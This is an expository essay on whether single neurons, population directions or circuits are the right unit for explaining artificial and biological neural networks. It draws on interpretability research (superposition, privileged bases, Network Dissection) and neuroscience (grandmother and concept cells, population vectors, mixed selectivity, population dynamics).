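# Neurons, Populations or Circuits: The Right Unit of Explanation in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks

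## What is being asked when people ask for the right unit?

A neural network is a system of many simple parts that pass signals to one another along connections of varying strength. A brain is a neural network whose parts are cells. An artificial neural network is a computer program with the same general design, and nearly every current AI system, from photo classifiers to chatbots, contains one. A training procedure adjusts the connection strengths, often billions of them, until the program does its task well. Because engineers do not set these strengths by hand, they end up with a working system but no account of how it works. Neuroscientists are in much the same position with the brain.

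Researchers in both fields try to explain a network by dividing it into parts and working out what each part does, so they have to decide what counts as a part. Some choose the single neuron. Others choose a pattern of activity over many neurons, because they think no single neuron carries the information. Still others choose the circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which assumes that the network has natural divisions.

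### Neurons and activation space

An artificial neuron does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

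With weights of 2 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Without this nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. In the same way, the activations of a layer of 256 neurons define a point in a 256-dimensional space. This is the layer's activation space, and each input to the network produces a point in it.

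A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write it as d = α·a₁ + β·a₂ + …, where the a's are activations and the researcher has to find the coefficients α, β and so on, since the network does not contain them. A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. A basis is a set of axes that is enough to locate every point. The neurons supply one basis, and rotating all their axes together gives another that locates points equally well.

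Biological neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes. A cell's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, and is the nearest thing in a brain to an activation. A tuning curve plots that rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge. In the classic example, cited in *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular orientations. The firing rates of a hundred recorded cells also define a point in a space with one axis per cell, so much of the geometry used for artificial networks applies to brains too. But a researcher can read every activation in an artificial network exactly and set it to any value, while someone recording from a brain gets a noisy sample of a small fraction of the cells.

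### One car, three descriptions

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found a neuron in one of its middle layers that responds to cars. Saying that this neuron responds to cars is already a useful explanation in terms of a single neuron.

They then looked at the weights coming into the neuron. Windows excite it in the upper part of its patch of the image, and wheels excite it in the lower part. This is a circuit explanation. It explains how the network detects a car from things that are not cars, which the first explanation leaves out.

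In the next layer, the car signal no longer has its own neuron and is spread over a number of neurons that respond mainly to dogs. None of these neurons represents cars alone, but a suitable combination of them can. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, which means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. Explaining how this layer represents cars requires a direction or, more loosely, a population of neurons.

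It is natural to describe one layer in terms of a neuron and the layer above it in terms of a direction. The circuit is not quite an alternative to either, because a circuit needs nodes, and Olah and colleagues let a node be a neuron or a direction. A researcher who chooses circuits still has to say what the nodes are.

### Rotating two neurons

For some layers, neurons and directions are two notations for the same facts. An example with two neurons shows where this stops being true.

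Let the layer represent two features, wheels with strength x and windows with strength y, neither ever negative. In the first version the features lie along the axes: neuron 1 has activation x and neuron 2 has activation y. Now rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees:

neuron 1 = (x − y)/√2

neuron 2 = (x + y)/√2

Neuron 2 now responds to both wheels and windows, while neuron 1's activity rises with wheels and falls with windows. An observer who studied them one at a time would say that both have mixed selectivity, the neuroscientist's term for cells that respond to combinations.

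No information is lost. A linear readout is a weighted sum of activations, with weights that the researcher picks so that the sum tracks some property of interest. In this case, (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 gives back x, and (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2 gives back y. The next layer of the network also takes weighted sums, so it could absorb the rotation into its weights and produce the same output. If networks only took weighted sums, calling the neurons or the mixtures the "real" units would just be a choice between two descriptions of the same computation.

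But the network also applies a ReLU to each neuron. The table follows three inputs through both versions of the layer.

| Wheels, windows | Features on the axes, after ReLU | Rotated, before ReLU | Rotated, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0, 1.41 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 2 | −1.41, 1.41 | 0, 1.41 |

On the original axes the ReLU changes nothing. In the rotated layer the second and third inputs come out identical, and no readout, linear or otherwise, can tell them apart any more. Whenever windows are stronger than wheels, neuron 1 goes silent and only the sum of the two features survives. (A large enough bias on neuron 1 would keep its total positive and save the information, but then the ReLU would be doing no work.)

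The loss happens because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it matters where the axes are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that such a layer has a privileged basis. A word embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word, does not have one. If all those lists are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, the model behaves identically, though its axes are completely different. There is therefore little point in asking what the seventeenth number in a word's list means. The paper usually keeps the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, where the question at least makes sense.

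They add that a privileged basis encourages features to align with it during training, but other pressures can outweigh this effect. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this to computer memory. Processors operate on bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information in the same byte but doesn't require them to.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether features line up with individual units in a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise scenes. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, they took the image regions where the unit was most active and measured their overlap with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as lamps or grass. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap passed a threshold.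 When they applied a random rotation to the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations produced smaller drops.

The rotated layer could discriminate between scenes exactly as well as the original, since one can rotate its output back before the next layer receives it. The rotation destroyed only the match between single axes and human concepts, so this is a narrower test than the toy case above. If concepts had lain in every direction alike, as an earlier finding had suggested, the count would have stayed about the same. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested. The threshold for overlap was lenient, at 4 percent of the combined area, though Bau and colleagues report that moving it did not change the ordering of the networks they compared. More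 seriously, the method can find only concepts for which somebody has drawn labels. The networks were also small image classifiers from the 2010s, and Elhage and colleagues observed that clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

Neuroscientists have the same question about axes, but they cannot answer it with many of their usual tools. Khosla and Williams point out that popular measures of similarity between two networks ignore rotations by design, so two populations with the same geometry score as identical even if no cell in one is tuned like any cell in the other. They built a measure that pairs individual neurons, allowing fractional pairings when one network is larger. If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect separate networks to share them. They found that single-unit tuning agrees above chance in deep layers of both artificial and biological networks, though this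 still leaves room for a great deal of mixing. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends the point to agreement between brains and artificial networks. It attributes the privileged axes to the constraints of the task, which is a different explanation from the one about the ReLU.

### Reading, using, and judging a unit

In the unrotated version of the two-neuron example, the next layer might give weight to the wheel neuron and none to the window neuron. A linear readout would still detect windows perfectly, even though the network makes no use of that information. Most arguments between supporters of neurons, populations and circuits at some point involve this difference between information being present and being used, because presence is far easier to show. Mueller and colleagues warn that probes, which are readouts fitted to labelled examples, can return many false positives for this reason.

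To find out what a network uses, one has to interfere with it. Ablation means removing or silencing a part and seeing what changes. In an artificial network the researcher runs an input normally, then runs it again with the part's activation fixed at zero or at its average over many inputs, and subtracts:

effect = output on the normal run − output with the part changed

If disabling part of an artificial network lowers the probability of the answer "car" from 0.9 to 0.3, the part had an effect of 0.6 on that input. In animals, experimenters silence cells and watch behaviour. A large effect shows that the network depended on the part, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it didn't, because other parts can compensate for the loss. Mueller and colleagues cite several cases of this in language models.

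Given all this, there are five things one would want from a unit of explanation.

1. A person can understand it alone. Olah regards this as the central requirement, by analogy with the variables of a computer program: a line of code is meaningless to someone who does not know what its variables stand for. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, a single weight has to be read in 25 ways.

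2. It has causal effects, which ablation or some similar intervention can demonstrate.

3. It recurs. It should mean the same thing from one input to the next, so that the description holds in every context, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls an ambitious hope. Ideally it should also turn up again when somebody trains a fresh network. Olah and colleagues found curve-detecting neurons in four different image networks and called their own evidence on this point anecdotal.

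4. The units together cover the network's behaviour. A handful of beautifully clear neurons explains little if most of what the network does goes on elsewhere.

5. The description is shorter than the network. The full list of weights satisfies the fourth requirement perfectly and explains nothing to anyone. Sharkey and colleagues mention description length as a possible better target for methods that now aim only to keep few units active at a time.

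Mueller and colleagues list five similar requirements for circuits: faithfulness to the full model, generalization to new data, completeness, minimality and interpretability. They note that researchers use "faithfulness" in contradictory senses. Some mean that the circuit reproduces everything the model does, including its mistakes, while others mean that it performs well on the task. They also doubt that one unit is best for every purpose. They suggest that neurons or even whole layers may work well for someone who only wants to locate a behaviour in a model, while someone with no idea how the model does a task would do better to start from directions learned by an algorithm. This is sensible advice for choosing a method, but it leaves open whether any of these units can meet all five requirements at once.

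## Why did neuroscience start from the single neuron?

Neuroscientists have used the name "neuron doctrine" for two claims. The anatomical claim is that the nervous system consists of separate cells. The functional claim is that a single cell's response is the right unit for explaining the brain, so if we knew what makes each cell fire, we would know what the brain is doing. Hardly anyone now disputes the anatomical claim. The functional claim is much less secure, but sharing a name with the anatomical one makes it look better supported than it is.

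### Separate cells

In 1873 Camillo Golgi discovered a silver stain that turns a nerve cell black, with all its branches, against a yellow background. Under the microscope the branches looked like a mesh, and Golgi concluded that the nervous system was one continuous web. Santiago Ramón y Cajal took up Golgi's stain in 1887 and reported a year later that the nerve cells in the brains of birds were not continuous. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, recounts that most biologists had accepted Cajal's view by the time the two men shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. Golgi never did. Electron microscopes settled the matter in the 1950s by showing individual cells that meet at synapses. (Some cells do connect directly through small channels, so the rule has exceptions.)

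None of this implies that a single cell's response means anything. Fitch points out that artificial networks also have separate units, but their computation depends on the structure of the network around a unit, not on the unit's own properties. In the wheels-and-windows example, the two neurons in the rotated layer were as separate as the unrotated ones, but neither stood for one thing.

Neurons are separate cells, but that doesn't make them the smallest useful parts. A biological neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites. Fitch argues that nonlinear events in these branches help give one cell roughly the processing capacity of an entire artificial network of the 1990s. If so, the basic steps of the computation might occur inside the cell.

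### Tuned cells and Barlow's dogmas

The functional claim came from recordings. A fine electrode near a cell picks up its spikes, and the experimenter can vary the stimulus to see what makes the cell fire. *Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998) calls measuring tuning curves, which show how a cell's response changes with the stimulus, the conceptually simplest approach in sensory physiology. A fibre in the auditory nerve, for instance, responds most strongly to one frequency of sound and less strongly to higher or lower ones.

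Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while they moved spots and bars of light across a screen. Small spots, which drive cells in the retina well, had little effect on cortical cells. A bar at the right angle made a cortical cell fire briskly, and turning the bar stopped the firing. What they called simple cells needed the bar at a particular angle and in a particular place, while complex cells responded to a bar at the right angle anywhere within a small region. In 1962 they suggested that a simple cell gets its tuning by adding up inputs from cells whose patches of the visual field lie in a row, and that a complex cell pools inputs from simple cells that prefer the same angle.

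Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring diagram to explain the tuning, much as window and wheel detectors explain the car neuron in InceptionV1. But they had measured the tuning and only inferred the wiring. Other researchers could also look for tuning in any part of the brain they could reach with an electrode.

Some had already found it in the frog. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalls the announcement by Jerome Lettvin and his associates, ten years before, that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow had worked on the same cells himself and at first did not believe much of it. By 1972 he had built a general theory on findings of this kind. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, stated it as five "dogmas", which in plain words are these:

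1. To understand the nervous system, study how cells interact. Larger and smaller scales are less useful, because behaviour depends on the pattern of these interactions.
2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can while keeping as few cells active as possible.
3. Each sensory cell has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire. Development and experience fit these trigger features to patterns that keep recurring in the animal's surroundings.
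4. Perceiving something corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very many high-level cells. Each of those cells stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
5. A high firing rate in such a cell means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Someone who explains brains by their circuits could readily accept the first dogma, since it is about interactions. The second became the basis of sparse coding models. Only the fourth and fifth give a single cell a meaning of its own. The fifth is hard to reconcile with ordinary tuning curves. A cell tuned to vertical edges may fire at the same moderate rate for a faint vertical edge and a strong tilted one, so its rate alone doesn't show which edge is present.

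### Grandmother cells and concept cells

*Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (Edwards, 2016) describes Barlow's view that the brain represents a grandmother with perhaps a thousand "cardinal" cells, each for some aspect such as a mouth or a nose. These cells combine as words do in a sentence. Barlow thought a grandmother was probably not important enough to have her own cell, although his fourth dogma is easily read to mean that every familiar object has one.

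The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke. In a course at MIT in about 1969, Lettvin told a story about a neurosurgeon who discovers cells that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive, stuffed, upside down or drawn as a caricature. The surgeon removes all several thousand of them from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, which cures his obsession with his mother. He then moves on to grandmother cells. Textbook authors used the term for an absurd theory to contrast with the idea that many cells jointly represent an object. But a few years before Lettvin's joke, Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar, which he called gnostic units. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* reviews both ideas, along with Barlow's cardinal cells and William James's much older "pontifical" cells.

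The grandmother-cell theory claims that only one cell responds to grandmother and that this cell responds to nothing else. Either claim could be true without the other. The best-known objection is that the death of one cell would erase the brain's representation of grandmother. This applies only if there is a single such cell, and Lettvin's version has thousands. Other objections apply even with thousands of cells. The brain would need new cells for every new thing it had to represent, and nothing learned about one object would carry over to similar ones.

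Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, then found human cells rather like Lettvin's. Awake epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and matters for memory, looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture made a cell fire, the researchers later showed the patient several different pictures of the same subject. One cell responded to Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and also to her written name. The response to the name is more impressive, because a photograph and a string of letters look almost nothing alike.

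Knowt's *Recitation Article 3*, a set of student notes on the paper, reports that the team recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were "multi-units", signals that may mix the spikes of several neighbouring cells. A first session used about 94 images on average. Only 132 units, about 13 percent, counted as responsive, and on average these responded to 2.8 percent of the images, or about two or three.

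A test with 94 pictures can easily make a cell look more specialised than it is. Suppose a cell responds to one in every 200 things its owner recognises, and the owner recognises 20,000 people, places and objects. The cell then has 100 things that make it fire. Show it 94 of the 20,000 at random, and the chances are:

- no response to any picture: 0.995⁹⁴ ≈ 62 percent
- a response to exactly one: 94 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹³ ≈ 29 percent
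- a response to two or more: about 8 percent

Among cells like this that respond to any picture, nearly four in five would respond to exactly one. An experimenter could reasonably label each of those as the cell for the person pictured, but the label would always be wrong because it would leave out the 99 other things the cell responds to.

Waydo and colleagues analyzed the recordings probabilistically and concluded that they fit a sparse code, in which each cell responds to a small fraction of stimuli. Given how much a person knows, that fraction still includes many things. It is also unlikely that only one cell responds to Jennifer Aniston, because a handful of electrodes samples a tiny part of the medial temporal lobe and the researchers would almost certainly have missed a lone cell. Quian Quiroga and his collaborators have themselves argued against calling these grandmother cells, and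 they are now usually called concept cells.

Some concept cells also respond to a person's spoken name. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that cells in this region tend to carry no sensory detail, and that a full memory also needs the neocortex, where the sensory features are. For example, recording an Aniston cell might show that a patient was thinking of Aniston, but not what Aniston was wearing.

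### Does a single cell make a difference?

An experimenter can evidently read a good deal from one cell. Whether the brain does so is a separate matter.

William Newsome and his colleagues compared single cells with the animals they belonged to. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots, only some of which moved in the same direction, and reported that direction. As they did so, the researchers recorded from cells in a brain area that specialises in visual motion. For each display, they calculated how often an ideal observer using only one cell's spikes would get the answer right. For many cells, the observer did about as well as the monkey, and for some it did better. But the observer has an advantage because it knows which cell to use, whereas the monkey's brain has to find the useful cells among many others. The comparison cannot show which cells the brain relies on.

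Houweling and Brecht stimulated one cell at a time in the barrel cortex of rats, the area that receives signals from the whiskers. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes how the rats first learned to lick in response to electrical pulses to the cortex, eventually even when the currents were small. The researchers then mixed in trials in which an electrode beside one cell made it fire a short burst, and catch trials with no stimulation. In 2008 they reported that rats licked more often when a single cell had been stimulated than on catch trials. The effect was small, amounting on average to a response in 5 percent of trials. It also varied a lot between cells, and was weak for excitatory cells and stronger for cells that inhibit their neighbours.

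Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) used the same method one stage earlier, stimulating single cells in the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex. The rats licked equally often with and without stimulation. This surprised the researchers, because the relay has relatively few cells, which should make each one matter more. They suggest that whisker signals are more distributed there than elsewhere in the system.

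A later experiment by Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, is more informative because the rats had to detect a touch, as they do in ordinary life, rather than the electrical stimulation itself. The touch was a whisker movement so slight that they often missed it. Stimulating most excitatory cells made no difference, but stimulating a few cells in the deep layers that already responded strongly to the whisker helped a great deal. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that what a cell responds to matches what the animal uses it for. The concept-cell researchers recorded from their cells without stimulating them.

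But a stimulated cell also activates others around it. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, cite earlier work in which strong stimulation of one excitatory cell activated about 2 percent of nearby excitatory cells and about 30 percent of nearby inhibitory ones. In the model presented in *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, excitation spreads through the surrounding network before inhibition can shut it down, and the animal detects the spread. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* reproduces the odd finding that the rats' responses depend little on the duration or strength of a constant current driving the cell, but heavily on whether the stimulation is regular or irregular. If a higher firing rate meant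 greater certainty, as in Barlow's fifth dogma, we would expect a stronger current to produce more licks.

Dalgleish and colleagues also measured how many cells must be active for a mouse to reliably report the stimulation. They gave cells in the barrel cortex a protein that makes them fire in response to light, aimed a laser at chosen groups of 5 to 200, and used a microscope to count how many became active (a little under half of the targets). Mice began to notice at about 14 active cells, and detection levelled off at about 37, which is very few for a cortex of many millions of cells. But the researchers chose cells for how well they had taken up the protein, without regard to tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what any of the cells represents.

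All of these animals had also practised, so training may have created some of their sensitivity. The mice's threshold fell with learning, and *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity* cites an experiment in which monkeys' threshold for noticing stimulation of their visual cortex fell from about 50 microamps to 5 over a few thousand trials.

### Only a cell receives a pattern

Edwards defends the single cell by asking what inside the brain has access to a pattern of activity. His argument doesn't require each cell to have a simple meaning. In an example with invented numbers, 73,456 of a million cells in the visual cortex are firing. A scientist with a complete recording might recognise a scene in the pattern, but no part of the brain receives the whole pattern. Each cell in one area receives branches from 6,228 of the cells, and each cell in another area from 18,992, with variation from one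 receiving cell to the next. The signals come together only on the dendrites of individual receiving cells. Edwards writes that supposing several cells share one percept is like supposing that a group of people can understand the news when each of them gets one word from the paper.

He concludes that a percept can only be in a single neuron, and that the brain holds a great many copies of each percept. This assumes that a percept belongs to whatever receives the signals, which someone who ties experience to the activity of the whole network would deny. The point about wiring does not depend on this assumption. A pattern that no cell receives can't have any effect as a pattern, which is a useful warning to anyone who reads patterns from large recordings.

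It gives much less support for making the single cell the unit of explanation. A cell's input is a pattern across thousands of other cells, so an account of that input has to describe a population. Edwards accepts this. In his view, the firing that carries a representation forward is distributed, and thousands of cells receive the same data, so the brain could presumably lose any one of them without much harm. The receiving cell also turns thousands of signals into a single train of spikes, so many different inputs must produce the same output, as they did in the rotated layer after the ReLU. The distinctions lost at this step can reach the rest of the brain only through the firing of other cells.

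## Why did many neuroscientists turn to populations?

Each simple cell that Hubel and Wiesel recorded fired for bars near one angle, which made single neurons look very informative. Most cells in the motor cortex, which directs voluntary movement, are far less selective. Almost any reach of the arm changes their firing, so researchers can learn little from one cell about where the arm is going. Yet a monkey can aim its arm precisely, and in the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues worked out how such unselective cells could specify a precise direction.

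### The population vector

*Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (2025) describes their first experiments, in which a monkey moved a handle from the centre of a table to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on. About 75 percent of the motor cortex cells active during the movements had a preferred direction. Each of these cells fired fastest for movements in that direction and more slowly the farther a movement pointed away from it.

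Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner then took the task into three dimensions, with buttons that the monkey reached out and pushed. In 1986 they reported that 224 of 282 cells fitted a simple curve:

firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, and b and k are constants that differ from cell to cell. The cell fires at b + k for its preferred direction, at b for movements at right angles to it, and at b − k for the opposite direction. A cosine falls off slowly at first, so a movement 30 degrees away from the preferred direction still produces 87 percent of the maximum increase above b.

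To combine the cells, the researchers gave each one an arrow along its preferred direction, C. The arrow's length is the cell's firing rate r minus its baseline b, and the arrow flips round if the rate is below baseline. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

P = (r₁ − b₁)C₁ + (r₂ − b₂)C₂ + …

Four cells are enough to show how this works for movements on a flat table. Suppose their preferred directions are right, up, left and down, and each has a b of 20 and a k of 10 spikes per second. The monkey moves its hand in a direction 30 degrees up from right.

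| Preferred direction | θ | Firing rate | Rate minus baseline | Arrow (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30° | 28.7 | 8.7 | 8.7, 0 |
| Up | 60° | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0, 5.0 |
| Left | 150° | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7, 0 |
| Down | 120° | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0, 5.0 |

The arrows add up to 17.3 right and 10 up, which is a direction of 30 degrees. No single cell's firing rate is enough to determine this direction. The cell that prefers rightward movement, for instance, fires at 28.7 whether the hand goes 30 degrees up or 30 degrees down.

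Real cells are noisy. If the "up" cell fired at 28 instead of 25, the estimate would shift to about 37 degrees, and if the "left" cell died, the estimate would shift to 49. With more cells, such errors tend to cancel. In the 1986 recordings, the population vector from all 224 cells was off from the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average, while vectors from 12 random cells were off by about 30.

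Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, analysed 475 such cells and described a code by which the population "could" determine the direction of a reach. The researchers added up the cells' contributions themselves, and the recordings don't show that anything in the monkey does the same. *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* reviews reasons to doubt that these cells represent direction at all. Cells show similar tuning when a monkey pushes against a force without moving its arm, and a change in the arm's posture can alter their tuning. Preferred directions might therefore be a side effect of controlling muscles. Even if so, the population vector would predict the movement just as well.

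The population vector departs only modestly from Barlow's view. It needs many cells, but each still has a simple label, its preferred direction. Other parts of the cortex contain many cells for which nobody could find a label.

### Mixed selectivity and the XOR problem

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for following rules and planning. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) report that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40 percent of randomly sampled cells there. If each cell had only one role, two or three such tasks would occupy the whole prefrontal cortex. They conclude that many cells have several roles and behave differently in different contexts, a property they call mixed selectivity.

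A small logic problem shows why this may be useful, even though it could look like disorder that the rest of the brain has to correct.

Suppose a monkey has to press a button if it sees a face or a light, but not if it sees both or neither. Logicians call this rule XOR, short for "exclusive or". Neuron 1 has an activity of 1 for the face and 0 otherwise, and neuron 2 does the same for the light. A downstream cell multiplies these activities by weights w₁ and w₂ and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. To follow the rule, it has to satisfy four conditions:

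- no face, no light, so stay silent: 0 ≤ t
- face only, so fire: w₁ > t
- light only, so fire: w₂ > t
- both, so stay silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The second and third conditions together give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so the fourth condition must fail, and no choice of weights works. More face cells and light cells would not help, and neither would a cell that adds the two signals, because the downstream cell could already add them.

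Now add neuron 3, whose activity is the product of the other two, so that it is active only when the monkey sees both. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 solve the problem:

| Face | Light | Neuron 3 (face × light) | Face + light − 2 × neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two neurons, the four situations are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Neuron 3 adds a third dimension and lifts one corner out of the square's plane, so a flat plane can now separate the pairs. The first two neurons already contained all the information, but in a form that a single downstream cell could not use.

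Neuron 3 has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The rotated wheel-and-window neurons, before the ReLU, had only linear mixed selectivity, since each was a weighted sum of two features. (Neither kind is superposition by definition, because superposition requires more features than dimensions.)

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for this kind of mixing in recordings from 237 prefrontal cells. Two monkeys saw two pictures in succession and had to remember both and their order. On recognition trials they then saw a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. On recall trials they then saw three pictures and had to look at the two they remembered, in the right order. The first picture was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two kinds of trial there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

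A traditional analysis looks for cells whose average response differs between tasks. The researchers removed these differences by adding noise to each cell's responses so that its average was the same on recognition and recall trials, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. A decoder that combined all the cells could still tell the two tasks apart. Its accuracy started at chance and rose as the monkey had more to remember.

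They then measured the dimensionality of the activity, using readouts like the downstream cell above. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into "fire" and "stay silent". The researchers estimated how many of these a linear readout could learn, testing it on trials that it had not trained on. If the number is N, the dimensionality is

d = log₂ N

With enough cells, d reached its maximum of 24, so a downstream cell could have learned practically any rule about the conditions. Simulated cells that each coded one variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or fewer than 256 of the 17 million sortings. To study populations larger than 237, the researchers made extra cells by relabelling the pictures in real recordings, so those results are extrapolations. A code with a separate "grandmother cell" for every condition would also give 24 dimensions, but the recorded cells were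 active in too many conditions to fit that description.

On correct recall trials, dimensionality was close to the maximum, which was 12 because only one kind of trial was involved. On error trials it dropped significantly, yet a decoder could still identify both pictures as accurately as on correct trials. Subtracting the nonlinear part of each cell's response nearly eliminated the difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials, while subtracting the linear part left it in place. The monkeys apparently still had the pictures in memory but lacked the nonlinear combinations they needed to act on them.

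This is still a correlation, because a lapse of attention could disrupt both the mixing and the answer without one causing the other. A similar result has been found in mice, however. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), mice had to combine two cues to know which way to turn. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86 percent less information about the combination on trials when the mice turned the wrong way.

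Not all cells have mixed selectivity. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found nonlinear mixing in more cells of the monkey's prefrontal cortex than of its posterior parietal cortex. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports that even in the prefrontal cortex, some cells are selective only for a number or only for a decision, while others combine the two.

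Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, suspect that some apparently pure cells are mixed cells that nobody has tested enough. Testing concept cells with a set of 94 pictures raises the same difficulty. They also point out that the label depends on which variables the researcher picks. A cell that encodes a target's position is pure if the variable is position, but mixed if the variables are the target's horizontal and vertical coordinates. I doubt that counting pure and mixed cells can settle much until researchers agree on the variables.

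### Manifolds and population dynamics

So far, this report has described each population by one pattern of firing for each condition. But firing changes from moment to moment, so the point that represents a population moves through activation space, which neuroscientists usually call the state space.

If 100 cells all follow the same two underlying patterns, each in its own proportions, two numbers describe the state of all 100. The points representing their joint activity at each moment then lie on a plane within the 100-dimensional space. Neuroscientists call such a surface, flat or curved, a manifold. They often find flat manifolds with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which activity varies most.

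Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, used this approach to return to the motor cortex. Traditional accounts treat a cell's firing as a function of the movement, such as its direction and speed. They proposed that the population's present state largely determines what it does next:

rate of change of r = f(r) + external input

where r is the list of all the firing rates. A pendulum works this way, since its position and speed now determine its position and speed a moment later. On a graph of position against speed, its state goes round in a loop.

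They found loops in the motor cortex too. After taking the six largest principal components, they searched for the plane in which activity rotated most strongly. In all four monkeys, the state rotated during the first fifth of a second of movement-related activity. The direction of rotation was the same for every reach, even when the reaches themselves went in opposite directions. Preparatory activity set the starting point of the rotation. One plane captured 28 percent of the variation in firing on average, and two or three planes captured 50 to 70 percent.

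This makes sense of single-cell activity that had looked baffling. During a reach, a cell may fire, fall silent and fire again, and its preferred direction may change along the way. We would expect this if each cell's activity is a mixture of a few shared rotations.

The rotations could be a by-product of ordinary tuning. Churchland and colleagues found no consistent rotation when they simulated cells tuned to the speed and direction of the hand, but tuned cells can produce loops if they respond with different delays. Suppose one cell repeats another's burst 50 milliseconds later. Plotting one cell's activity against the other's gives a loop, and if a reach in the opposite direction turns both bursts into dips, the loop still runs the same way round.

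Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham devised a stricter test in 2017. They generated random surrogate data that kept the real recordings' correlations across times, cells and conditions, but had no other structure. If a population-level finding is just as strong in the surrogates, these simpler features are enough to account for it. The rotations in motor cortex were stronger in the real data, so the simpler features were not enough to account for them. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) also supports a dynamical explanation of activity during reaching. But the rotations are weak or absent when monkeys grasp objects instead of reaching, so they are not a general law of motor cortex.

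*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) applied the approach to decisions. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Single prefrontal cells typically reflected a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice. Using regression, the researchers found a separate direction in state space for each of the four, so they could separate these signals using the activity of the whole population.

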